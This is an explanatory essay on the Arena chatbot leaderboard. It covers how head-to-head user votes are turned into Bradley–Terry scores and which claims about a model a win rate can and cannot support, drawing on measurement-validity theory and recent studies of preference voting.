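# What a win rate over user prompts measures, and which claims about a model it supports

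## How votes between two answers become a win rate

Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, two anonymous chatbots each write an answer, and the visitor picks the better one. The site uses millions of these choices to calculate a score for every model, and publishes the scores as a leaderboard. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and two other universities started it in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and then, on 28 January 2026, Arena. The founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), describes it as one of the most referenced leaderboards in the field, widely cited by leading AI developers. People tend to read a high place on it as a sign that a model satisfies its users better, gets more answers right, does more useful work or serves people's interests. These are different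 claims, and how far the votes support any of them depends on how visitors come to vote and how the site turns the votes into scores.

The site has grown since 2024. In June 2026 its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, with over 10 million visitors a month (*$100M in eight months*). Those figures cover the whole platform, which also has tables for images, video, web search and code. The table for ordinary text chat, the Text Arena, drew on 9,241,799 votes about 427 models on 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026). Some of the newer rankings, such as the one for AI agents, are not based on votes alone. Arena sells evaluations to AI laboratories and other firms, and in October 2026 it announced a $200 million investment at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

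The French Ministry of Culture and DINUM, the state's digital directorate, run a public counterpart to Arena called Compar:IA, which opened in October 2024 and collects votes mainly from French speakers. The ministry also offers it as a teaching tool. The platform's own paper, *compar:IA* (2026), reports over 600,000 prompts and more than 250,000 votes by 7 February 2026. Arena is much larger, but Compar:IA releases data under open licences, after a privacy filter, so other people can recompute its ranking. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) uses the July 2026 release, which holds roughly 208,000 user reactions to at least 119 models.

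### One battle

Suppose a user wants help with a letter disputing a parking fine. The user types the request into Arena, which sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled only A and B. Arena suggests no prompts, because Chiang and colleagues wanted the requests to be varied and close to real use. If neither answer stands out, the user can write again and see how both models continue, but most users don't. Conversations in the Arena data up to January 2024 averaged 1.3 turns, and in the French data only about 11% of the decisive battles that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed had gone past the first turn when the user voted.

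The user can then press one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, "tie", or "both are bad". Choosing A or B counts as a decisive vote. The user can also leave without voting. In June 2025 LMArena, as it was then called, told visitors that they didn't have to vote if they were unsure, and it doesn't pay anyone for voting.

Arena reveals the models' names after the user votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the user cast it while the models were anonymous, so votes between two models that the user picked by name don't count. The founding paper also describes a keyword filter that removes conversations mentioning the name of a model or its maker. As Arena's *How It Works* explains, the user can keep chatting after voting, but Arena draws a new pair of models after every vote, even within the same chat. A battle consists of one prompt, two answers from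 unnamed models and one vote.

Chiang and colleagues asked users to pick the better answer rather than give a mark out of ten, because tens of thousands of strangers will not share a marking scheme. But a decisive vote doesn't show how good the winning answer was, or by how much it won. The letter a user prefers may be excellent or just less bad than the other, and the vote looks the same in either case. Users can record that neither answer was good enough only by pressing the fourth button.

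Compar:IA follows much the same steps, with a vote for one side or a tie, but differs in how it pairs models. In the French data, 72% of the decisive votes came from random pairs, 19% from pairs that users selected, 8% from battles that deliberately set a large model against a small one, and 2% from battles between small models.

### From votes to scores

The simplest summary of the votes is a win rate, the share of battles that a model wins against a stated opponent or set of opponents. Counting votes is enough to calculate it for two models that have often been paired, but not for a whole leaderboard. Nine million votes across the 90,951 possible pairs of 427 models average about a hundred per pair. Arena also spreads the votes unevenly and retires old models, so many pairs will never have been compared.

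To fill the gaps Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor a single score and derives every pairwise win probability from the difference between two scores. If s_A and s_B are the scores of models A and B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(s_A − s_B)/400))

The 400 is a convention familiar from chess ratings. It sets the size of a point so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A score on this scale is called an Arena score. Chiang and colleagues write the same relation with natural exponentials, and multiplying their coefficients by 400/ln 10 (about 173.7) converts them to points.

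| Lead in points | Odds of winning | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.06 to 1 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 1.33 to 1 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |

The gaps at the top of the leaderboard are small when converted to win rates. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the Text Arena with 1,527 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. With a seven-point lead, Carbon would be expected to win 51.0% of battles between the two. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, in fifteenth place with 1,493 points, would win about 45% of its battles against Carbon. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model with 1,305 points, would win about 22%.

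A win rate can also be converted into a point lead. A model that wins 60 of 100 battles has odds of 1.5 to 1, which is a lead of about 70 points. Because points are logarithms of odds, leads can be added. If A beats B two times for every loss (120 points) and B beats C three times for every loss (191 points), A's predicted lead over C is 311 points, or six wins for every loss, even if users have never compared A and C directly. Adding leads this way makes it possible to produce a full ranking from a sparse set of battles, but it is valid only to the extent that one number per model describes how users choose.

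A program searches for the scores that would make the recorded verdicts most probable. Arena sends more battles to closely matched pairs, whose outcomes are least certain. To keep these pairs from dominating the fit, Chiang and colleagues divide each battle's weight by the probability that its pair would be chosen. Arena also adds terms to the fit for style adjustment, which compares models as if their answers had the same length and formatting.

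Before December 2023 the site reported Elo scores, from the chess rating system that Bradley–Terry resembles. The founders switched to Bradley–Terry because its coefficients are better suited to statistical estimation. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports a comparison of rating systems that supports dropping Elo, because Elo rankings depended heavily on how the user configured the system. Bradley–Terry could be accurate, but only when every model had a similar number of comparisons. With uneven numbers, a newcomer could look stronger than it was. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the public release of the leaderboard code, includes a reweighting step for models with fewer battles.

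Every score also comes with a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in which votes came in. Arena gives models separate ranks even when their scores are equal. On 22 November, for example, Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder both had 1,512 points but ranked third and fourth. Arena also shows a "rank spread", the best and worst ranks that the confidence intervals allow, and treats two models as tied when their spreads overlap. This kind of tie depends on the precision of the scores and is unrelated to the "tie" button.

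### What moves a score besides the model

A bare win rate depends heavily on the opponents. If half of Gemini 4 Carbon's battles were against Gemini 4 Argon and half against Granite 4.1 8B, the formula would give it a win rate of about 65%. Against Argon alone, the same model would have a win rate of 51%. Bradley–Terry scores correct for this if the one-score assumption holds, but their zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores have meaning. Zilinskas and colleagues set the average of all models at 1,000, which makes each score depend on which models are on the list. Adding one very weak model, 500 points below the average, to a list of 116 would raise every other model's score by about four points without any new votes for them. A score from Arena therefore cannot be compared directly with a score from Compar:IA.

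Ratings also change over time. Gemini 3.8 Flash joined the Text Arena on 2 September 2026, and some time later Arena listed it at 1,493 and Muse Spark 1.2 at 1,500. By 22 November, Gemini 3.8 Flash was ahead, with 1,498 to Muse Spark 1.2's 1,493. In win rates the change is tiny, from 51.0% for Muse Spark to 49.3%, and it may be sampling noise, though new opponents or a different run of prompts could also have produced it. The choice of prompts can change a lead even on a single day. When Arena (2026) counted only the roughly three million votes on software and IT, Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over second place fell from seven points to one.

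Sometimes the cause is a change in the rules. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its direct chats, in which a user normally talks to one model, into battles between two models drawn at random. It began counting votes from these battles on 12 May, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), and planned to add the earlier votes, going back to March, over the following month. It warned that some scores would shift slightly. The new battles start in the middle of a conversation and tend to involve longer and harder requests, especially for coding. Arena found that they favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the earlier turns, so it added a term to the fit for each bias. In July it also recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in four tables, though not in the Text Arena, using votes cast from 1 July onwards.

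A win rate also depends on how votes for neither answer are counted. If A wins 40 of 100 battles, B wins 30, and the other 30 end in "tie" or "both are bad", dropping those 30 gives A a win rate of 40 out of 70, or 57%. Counting each as half a win gives 55%, and counting only outright wins over all battles gives 40%. On the Arena scale, A leads by 50 points under the first method and 35 under the second. Zilinskas and colleagues keep only decisive votes. Chiang and colleagues set out their method mainly for decisive votes but allow a tie to enter as a value between a loss and a win. In the battles that Arena takes from direct chats, it discards sessions in which the user skips the vote, so every battle that counts is decisive. A "51% win rate" can therefore mean 51% of the people who had a preference, or something closer to 51% of everyone who voted, and the gap between the two widens as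 ties become more common. Dropping the "tie" and "both are bad" votes or counting them as half-wins also removes the distinction between two good answers and two useless ones.

### Construct, estimand and validity

Three terms from measurement theory help keep these matters apart, and a phone's step counter illustrates them. The construct is the property that people take a measurement to reflect, which for a step counter is usually how physically active the phone's owner is. The estimand is the exact quantity that a statistic is supposed to estimate, defined before any question of sampling error. Here it is the average number of steps per day that the owner takes while carrying the phone, over a given period of weeks. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of the number, so it can differ between interpretations of the same number. An average of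 4,000 steps a day may be good evidence that an office worker walks less than last year but poor evidence that a keen swimmer is unfit. Recording for another six months would make the swimmer's average more precise, but it would still be poor evidence of unfitness.

The estimand of a win rate is an average of users' verdicts over particular prompts, opponents and dates, with some rule for ties. More votes bring the published score closer to that average. Establishing whether the average reflects a construct such as satisfaction or correctness requires other evidence, such as checking the answers against the facts or asking the same users again after they have used the answers.

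## Stating the claim and what it assumes

In May 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, introduced the model Gemini 2.5 Pro at a company event. According to ZDNet Korea, he said it ranked first in every ranking on the LMArena leaderboard. People use a rank like this as evidence for at least seven different claims, and which of them a listener can properly conclude depends on how much the listener is willing to assume.

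The list below orders the claims by how much they require of the votes, from least to most. A and B are models, A has the higher score, and the user is again the person disputing a parking fine.

1. These voters chose A more often in these months. This is a statement about the record. It assumes that the site registered each vote as the user meant it, and that whoever quotes the figure also gives the rule for ties. If A and B have rarely met, it also relies on the Bradley–Terry model's prediction.
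2. A stated population would prefer A's answers at first sight. The population might be the staff of a housing charity or all adults in France, but someone has to name it. The added assumption is that the voters and their prompts resemble that population and its prompts in whatever affects the choice. "At first sight" belongs in the claim because most votes are first-look judgements, which users give just after reading two answers and before using or checking either.
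3. That population would be more satisfied with A. Satisfaction means how well an answer pleases the user who asked, by that user's own lights. The claim assumes that a quick choice between two answers predicts how pleased people will be with one answer, seen alone and put to use. The user may like A's letter on Monday and think less of it when the council rejects the appeal.
4. A is more correct. Correctness is a matter of whether an answer's claims are true or its solution works, whatever the user thinks of it. This claim assumes that voters notice errors and mark them down by more than they reward tone, length or confidence. Someone who asks about the deadline for an appeal usually doesn't know it.
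5. A is more useful for a task. Task usefulness is the difference an answer makes to the result, speed or cost of the actual work. The assumption here is that the better-liked text still comes out ahead after the user has paid for it, checked it and edited it.
6. A better serves its users' interests. This is helpfulness in the alignment sense, which means serving people's real intentions and longer-term interests, honestly and without undue harm. It assumes that people choose the answer that is good for them. A user with a hopeless case might prefer a fiery letter to the advice to pay before the fine goes up.
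7. A is the better or more capable model. This assumes that one general quality exists, that it drives the votes more than anything else about the answers does, and that it carries over to work nobody has put to a vote.

The later claims don't imply the earlier ones. A model can be more correct and still please people less, so proving that it is more correct wouldn't show that people are more satisfied with it, or vice versa. A league table most readily suggests claim 7. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) put quotation marks around "best" when he described the site as a leaderboard of the best models, and added that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores.

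### Argument-based validation

Psychologists and examiners faced this problem long before chatbots were ranked. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." In 1989 Samuel Messick sorted the evidence that might bear on an inference into five sources: the content of the test, how people respond to it, its internal structure, its relations with other measures, and the consequences of using it. The field adopted his scheme as its standard in 1999. But *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) notes that the five sources give little guidance on which evidence to collect first.

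As *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* recounts, Michael Kane, another specialist in educational measurement, formalised his argument-based approach to validation in 1990, building on Cronbach and Messick. Whoever wants to use a score first writes down the intended interpretation and use, along with every inference between the raw observations and the final decision. This is the interpretation-use argument. They then weigh the evidence for each inference, which produces the validity argument. Cook and Hatala advise starting with the most doubtful assumption, because abundant evidence for a sound step does not support a weak one.

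Kane's chain has four inferences (scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision), and each can fail while the others hold. Suppose a trainee doctor practises lumbar punctures on a mannequin while an examiner fills in a checklist. Scoring turns what the trainee did into a mark. Generalization goes from a handful of marks to how the trainee would do across all exercises of that sort. Extrapolation goes from performance on mannequins to performance on patients, and the decision is whether to let the trainee work unsupervised.

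On a leaderboard, the scoring inference is that a vote records the user's verdict on the two answers, but that verdict isn't always considered. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 LMArena votes from April to July 2025 and found over 1,000 prompts that were only a greeting, such as "hi there". The two replies often hardly differed, yet users picked a winner in 79% of these battles. Jung and colleagues interpret these votes as arbitrary choices that add noise to the rankings, but greetings alone can't distort the results much. If one vote in a hundred were a coin toss, a true win rate of 60% would appear as 59.9%.

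Generalization extends a result from the recorded battles to new ones in which similar visitors type similar prompts. Confidence intervals account for the part of the uncertainty in this step that is due to chance. A hospital that wants to know what its nurses would prefer needs more than generalization, because its nurses and their questions may be unlike the site's visitors and their prompts. For such a population, even claim 2 rests partly on extrapolation. Claims 3 to 7 do so for any population, because they concern something other than a first-look choice.

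The decision inference is easy to overlook because a true score seems to justify acting on it. Cook and Hatala give a medical counterexample. The blood test for prostate-specific antigen is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, but it is no longer widely recommended for screening. Antigen levels are often high in men without cancer, the test leads to needless biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often doesn't improve the outcome. The test is still useful for monitoring men who have already been diagnosed and treated. Similarly, even if A writes better answers than B, a firm could be wrong to switch to A if B costs a tenth as much and its answers are good enough.

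| Claim | Inference that carries it | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chosen more often | Scoring | An audit of the recorded votes and the tie rule |
| 2. Preferred at first sight by a stated population | Generalization, plus extrapolation if the population isn't the site's own visitors | Fresh votes from a random sample of that population, on its own prompts |
| 3. More satisfying | Extrapolation | Ratings from users after they have used the answers |
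| 4. More correct | Extrapolation | Answers checked against facts, or code that someone has run |
| 5. More useful for a task | Extrapolation | Trials that record results, time and cost |
| 6. Better for users' interests | Extrapolation | Checks of honesty, and outcomes for users over months |
| 7. Better or more capable | Extrapolation | Agreement with many unlike tests of capability |

### How much evidence each claim needs

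*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to AI evaluation. It starts with the claim and distinguishes claims about a criterion from claims about a construct. A criterion, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook, can be measured directly, while a construct, such as mathematical reasoning, can only be measured through proxies. The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence it needs.

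Salaudeen and colleagues use the example of GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They consider three increasingly broad claims that people might base on the same high score: that AI systems can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in those subjects, that they can answer specialised scientific questions in general, and that they have general reasoning abilities which transfer beyond human specialisms. To support the last claim, someone would have to show, among other things, that GPQA tests reasoning rather than memorised knowledge.

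The same exercise works for preference votes. Claim 2 concerns a criterion of the same kind that the votes measure, so the open questions are whether the prompts cover what the population asks and whether the result holds outside the site. Claim 5 can also concern a criterion if someone names the task. Suppose a firm cares about how many minutes its staff need to close a support ticket. Arena didn't measure minutes, so the firm needs evidence that Arena scores predict them, a property psychologists call criterion validity. If the scores of ten models correlated strongly with their average ticket times, the firm could use the scores to choose an eleventh, even without a theory of what makes an answer good.

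Claims 6 and 7 have no such shortcut, because "interests" and "capability" are constructs. The scores would have to correlate with other measures of the same property (convergent validity) and be independent of unrelated properties, perhaps cheerfulness or the use of bullet points (discriminant validity). Cronbach and Meehl thought that a construct gets its meaning from a network of relations to other constructs and to observable results, which they called a nomological network. Salaudeen and colleagues say that AI lacks an explicit network of this kind. So two people who dispute whether A is more capable than B may not agree on what else should be true if it were.

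In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked at how often benchmark makers do this work. They had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks and break each into a phenomenon, a task that stands for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim. For GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Bean and colleagues judged it generally valid for school maths, but asked for more clarity where people use it to make claims about logical reasoning. Across the 445 benchmarks, only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

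By these standards, Arena does some things unusually well. Its prompts come from people who typed them of their own accord, whereas fewer than 10% of the reviewed benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and it publishes confidence intervals. Its main weakness is that it doesn't define the phenomenon being measured. Each voter decides what "better" means, and someone reading the table may take it to mean something else.

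*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes from gaps like these that the systematic lack of evidence for construct validity makes many benchmarks largely useless and misleading. Salaudeen and colleagues would instead narrow the claim until the evidence supports it, which seems the better policy for a win rate. Even if claim 7 failed, claim 2 would be unaffected, and it may be most of what matters to someone building a chat app whose users decide within a minute whether to stay.

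### From "first on LMArena" to "buy this model"

Hassabis's statement, as ZDNet Korea reports it, asserts no more than claim 1. LMArena's rules give the scoring step some support, since the site published scores only for models the public could use and described its rule as "it's the community's votes that decide the outcome". But a rank doesn't show the margin, and at the top of the table the higher-ranked model's chance of winning can be only slightly better than even.

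The next step is to infer from those battles what other people would prefer. First place in every ranking supports this inference, since a lead that came only from, say, programming questions would disappear in the other tables. The support is weaker than it seems, though, because the tables overlap. In Chiang and colleagues' slides for the machine-learning conference ICML, the coding table held 280,000 of the 1.5 million votes in the overall table. The same community also votes on every subject. If its members prefer long answers whatever the subject, a wordy model will lead in every table, and readers won't be able to tell from the agreement between tables that length is the reason.

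Suppose a listener runs a company's help desk and is thinking of buying access to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They need claim 5 to hold for that particular task. The model's rank is evidence of which answers LMArena visitors prefer at first sight, but not of price or the trouble of switching. The argument for buying also assumes that the company's customers would prefer the same answers, that those answers would solve their problems, and that the gain would outweigh the price and the trouble of switching. The buyer could learn more than the rank shows about whether the model solves customers' problems by spending an afternoon running fifty old support tickets through two models.

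Hassabis did not need to say that ranking first made the model the best one available. An audience at a product launch can infer that from "first", and then nobody has to defend the claim. Hind (2025) argues in *Gaming the Arena* that a "viral" desire to capture attention, inside and outside the AI community, drives the spread of arenas. If he is right, a rank alone serves that desire well, because it attracts attention without committing anyone to an interpretation. Anthropic took more of a risk in a 2024 launch table, reproduced by Salaudeen and colleagues, that presented GPQA as a measure of graduate-level reasoning. That label may claim too much, but it names a construct, so others can test it.

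### The founders' case and the critics' case

In the same ICML slides, Chiang and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric", which asserts claim 3. This view grew out of dissatisfaction with existing benchmarks. According to ZDNet Korea, the team concluded in 2023 that these were no longer enough for chatbots, and that what users find useful differs fundamentally from what scores well on them. The team considered having one AI model grade another, but gave up the idea because AI judges favoured long answers and had trouble with maths and reasoning.

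Ion Stoica, one of the founders, said he had asked experts to do the evaluating, but nearly all of them refused for lack of time. Angelopoulos defended using non-experts on principle. He argued that the world is moving away from treating experts as the final judges of everything, and that a person can hold a valuable opinion without a doctorate. This is a strong argument for claims 2 and 3, because an expert doesn't know what other people prefer better than they do themselves. It supports claim 4 much less, because whether a drug dose is right doesn't depend on how many people like the answer.

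In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), several of whom also built the original site, also argue that the person who judges the answers on Arena wrote the prompt, and only that person knows the intent behind it. An outside expert given the prompt "make this shorter" can't tell whether the user wanted half the length or a tenth. Miroyan and colleagues say they don't treat the preferred answer as the objectively correct one, so they don't assert claim 4.

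To check that users weren't voting at random, three experts judged 100 samples. Excluding ties, experts and users agreed 68% of the time, where coin tossing would give 50%. The margin of error is about nine points either way, so the votes clearly carry some signal. The agreement rate doesn't show who was right in the other 32%. The users may have known what they meant, or the experts may have spotted mistakes that the users missed.

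The founders are less careful about this boundary in their own demonstration than Miroyan and colleagues are. In the ICML slides, an imaginary voter rejects one answer for a "wrong interpretation", approves of the other as "Correct, well organized", and clicks the button for B. The asker is the best judge of whether a model misread the question, but may not be able to tell whether the answer is correct. Showing voters who can tell makes the vote seem to support claim 4, when it supports claim 3 at most.

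Landgrebe and Smith (2026) state the opposing view most bluntly in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They write that preference leaderboards measure "the persuasiveness of outputs to typical users on typical queries", and contrast this with performance in sustained, consequential tasks that take many turns. This contradicts claims 5 and 7, but they accept a version of claim 2. They may concede too much, since Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of the LMArena prompts were about programming and software, which is hardly typical of the public.

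Landgrebe and Smith collected no data on persuasion. They hold that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, and their remarks on leaderboards answer people who cite rising scores against that thesis. Their evidence comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which reports that some companies privately tested many variants of a model and that the site gave proprietary models more battles. Singh and colleagues conclude that developers fit their models to Arena "rather than general model quality". If so, claim 7 is doubtful, but it doesn't follow that models win votes by being persuasive, because a model could also fit Arena's prompts by getting better at the programming questions that visitors like to ask.

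Singh and colleagues don't reject votes as such either. In slides for NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, they said that large-scale evaluation by users, "done right", can provide a valuable signal. Jung and colleagues take a similar position. They object that people use preference judgements in ways that "blur their intended scope", and they cite earlier studies in which these judgements favoured perceived helpfulness but only weakly constrained factual correctness, honesty and safety. This objection casts doubt on claims 4 and 6 but not on claim 2.

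The two sides contradict each other less often than their tone suggests. The founders assert that votes show satisfaction, and the critics mostly deny that votes show usefulness, honesty or general quality. They disagree over the word "ultimate". It could mean that a better model is just one that satisfies people more. Claim 7 would then restate claim 3, and no finding about errors could count against it. A model that pleased its users more would count as better even if it gave them the wrong dose. Or "ultimate" could mean that satisfaction is the best available sign of the other qualities. That is an empirical claim, and it needs evidence that satisfied users also tend to get correct answers, finished tasks and honest advice. Both readings also need the step from claim 2 to claim 3, which a vote for the better of two answers doesn't justify.

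## Working out what quantity the number estimates

The inference from claim 2 (first-sight preference) to claim 3 (satisfaction) can fail. Even if every user knew exactly how much each answer pleased them and always voted for the more pleasing one, the model with the higher win rate could still please users less on average, because a win rate counts preferences but does not measure how strong they are.

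### The average behind a win rate

Take a user u with a prompt x, and let p(u, x) be the probability that this user prefers A's answer to B's. It is a probability rather than a plain yes or no because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and because people waver. Let D be the prompt population, the mix of users and prompts over which the win rate is an average. The win rate of A over B is then

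W(A, B) = E[p(u, x)], for (u, x) drawn from D

where E stands for expected value, an average that gives each combination of user and prompt the weight it has in D. Suppose two-thirds of the prompts concern code, where users prefer A 60% of the time, and one-third are letters, where they prefer A 45% of the time. W is 55%, and a different mix of prompts would change it without any change in either model.

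Ties complicate the average. If a(u, x) and b(u, x) are the chances of a vote for A and a vote for B, and the remaining votes go to "tie" or "both are bad", a win rate over decisive votes alone is

W(A, B) = E[a(u, x)] / (E[a(u, x)] + E[b(u, x)])

Under this rule, prompts that produce decisive votes more often count for more. Suppose that on half of the prompts users always pick a winner, and A wins 60% of the time. On the other half, users pick a winner only one time in five, and A wins 30% of those decisive votes. The plain average of 60% and 30% is 45%, but the win rate over all decisive votes is 55%, because most of them come from the first half. Prompts that produce a clear preference may not be typical of what people ask.

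### A share of preferences, not an average of satisfaction

Suppose users could rate every answer on a ten-point scale. On seven prompts out of ten A is better by 1 point, and on the other three it is worse by 4. A wins 70% of the battles, which gives it a lead of 147 points on the Arena scale. But the average difference in satisfaction is (7 × 1 − 3 × 4) / 10 = −0.5, so moving everyone from B to A would lower mean satisfaction by half a point. A user casts one vote whether the difference is 1 point or 4, so the votes can't show this loss.

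Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give a more realistic example in *Distributional Preference Learning*. A company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. The high-income customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave it out. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but it deprives poorer students of information they need to afford college. If 80% of the customers are well off, the answer without the grant gets 80% of the votes, however much the other 20% lose.

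Let d be a user's satisfaction with model A's answer minus their satisfaction with model B's. Ignoring exact ties, A's win rate is above 50% when the median of d is above zero, and A's mean satisfaction is higher than B's when the mean of d is above zero. If d is spread symmetrically around its mean, the median equals the mean, so win rate and mean satisfaction rank the models in the same order. The two orders can differ when the spread is lopsided, as it is when A is usually a little better than B and occasionally much worse.

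Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of alternatives. Bradley–Terry scores rank the alternatives by mean satisfaction if satisfaction with each one varies independently around its mean, with the same distribution for all of them, and if small differences can occur in either direction. Two models with similar strengths and failures might come close to meeting these conditions, but a cautious model and an erratic one probably don't.

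Better statistical methods would not remove the need for such assumptions. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of mean satisfaction from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The ten-prompt example shows why. If A were worse by 1 point instead of 4 on its three bad prompts, users would cast the same votes, but A's mean satisfaction would be 0.4 points higher than B's instead of 0.5 lower.

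Even where the order is right, the size of a lead is a poor guide to the size of the benefit, because a small but consistent advantage can produce a high win rate. If d is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, the win rate is Φ(m/s), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. A model that is better by a tenth of a point on average, with a standard deviation of a tenth of a point, wins 84% of its battles, while a model that is better by a full point on average, with a standard deviation of four points, wins only 60%.

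A defender of win rates can reply that a share of preferences is the fairer quantity, because it gives every vote the same weight and nobody has to decide whether one person's 4 points equal another's. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that it could be dangerous to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences. This defence is reasonable, but it changes what claim 3 can mean. A 70% win rate supports the claim that A's answer would please the user more on most occasions, as far as first-look judgements go. It supports the claim that average satisfaction would be higher with A only when combined with an assumption about how strong the preferences are.

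### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Votes that pick a winner also don't show how satisfied users were, but votes for "both are bad" give some indication. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses those votes to check whether satisfaction can change while the result of the comparison stays the same.

The analysis used 1,260,967 votes that Arena collected between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that didn't change during that time. Some were dated versions that the developer published as fixed, such as OpenAI's gpt-4-0314, and others had weights that anyone could download. In the analysis's account of how people vote, each user has a threshold that an answer must reach. If neither answer reaches it, the user rejects both. Otherwise, the user picks the better one. Given answers worth 5 and 6, a user with a threshold of 4 votes for the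 second answer and a user with a threshold of 7 presses "both are bad", although they agree about which answer is better.

Chen and colleagues then estimated how the verdicts on the same pair of models changed from month to month, in percentage points:

| Change per month | May 2023 to August 2024 | January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for "both are bad" | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| Decisive votes | −1.62 | −1.96 |
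| Votes for "tie" | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | +0.13 | 0.00 |

The change in the first row is large, since "both are bad" made up only 17.1% of these votes on average. Over the months of 2024 in the data, the change adds up to about 14 points. In the same months, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the stronger model's share of decisive votes was −1.9 to +1.9 points. That share was less steady in 2023, when it fell as far as 9.4 points below its May level. Few people voted in those early months, and they compared a small set of models. Even so, the flat trend describes only 2024 and may not hold for other periods.

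Chen and colleagues found an increase of 1.30 points a month even on easy, single-turn English prompts, so harder prompts don't fully explain the rise. They also found that verdicts became harsher by 1.90 points a month among voters they could follow over time by network address, so the rise wasn't due only to a change in who was voting. People who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues conclude that users' standards rose as AI improved. Their data don't show whether users raised their threshold or examined the same answers more closely, and end too early to show whether standards are still rising.

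Between May 2023 and August 2024, the average rating of the models in battle across the platform rose by 245 points. The average model of August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against the average model of May 2023. Yet users rejected both answers in 19.4% of all battles in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Rising scores are therefore weak evidence that users are more satisfied with the answers they get.

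Someone who needs to know whether a model is good enough, not just better than another, would learn more from its share of "both are bad" votes. Each of these votes applies to two answers at once, and the share is comparable only between votes from the same period. Chen and colleagues show how to correct for the period. For eighteen unchanged models, the share on pairs that included the model rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. After they subtracted the monthly changes on pairs that didn't include the model, the average rise was 0.19 points a month.

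### When one score can stand for many users

With two models, the win rate at least describes the votes correctly. A leaderboard reduces the votes on hundreds of models to one score per model, which can misrepresent those votes. This can happen with as few as three models and three equal-sized groups of users.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
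| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two to one. Groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A, again by two to one. On the Arena scale, odds of two to one are a lead of 120 points. A would have to be 120 points above B, B 120 above C, and C 120 above A, which is impossible. If every pair has the same number of votes, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score. It then predicts even odds in every battle, although the actual odds are two to one. The models would look interchangeable in the table, even though every user has a clear favourite.

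The result is worse if users have never compared A with C. The model would then predict from the other two pairs that A beats C by four to one, when C actually beats A by two to one.

Strong cycles seem uncommon in Arena's votes. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, report that statistical models designed to represent cycles barely improved predictions of votes not used to fit them. But users can disagree deeply without producing a cycle, and the fit still has to combine their preferences somehow.

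Siththaranjan and colleagues studied reward models, which developers use to train chatbots on human preferences and which rely on the same Bradley–Terry fit. They showed that when all pairs are equally common, the fitted scores rank the alternatives by Borda count. In a Borda election, each ballot gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked lower. For a model on a leaderboard, the Borda count amounts to its average win rate against all the others. The scores follow this order because the best fit makes each model's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the model with more actual wins must receive the higher score. In the three-group cycle, every model wins half of its battles, so all three scores are equal.

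Under a Borda count, the order of two models can depend on a third. Suppose 60% of users prefer A to B. With only these two on the list, A leads. Now add C, a weaker model in the style of B, without changing anyone's preference between A and B. 60% of users rank the three A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its battles against each rival. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the fit puts B about 53 points above A and predicts that B would win 58% of their battles, though A wins 60%. Arena doesn't collect equal numbers of votes for each pair, but the reweighting that Chiang and colleagues described brings the fit closer to that condition.

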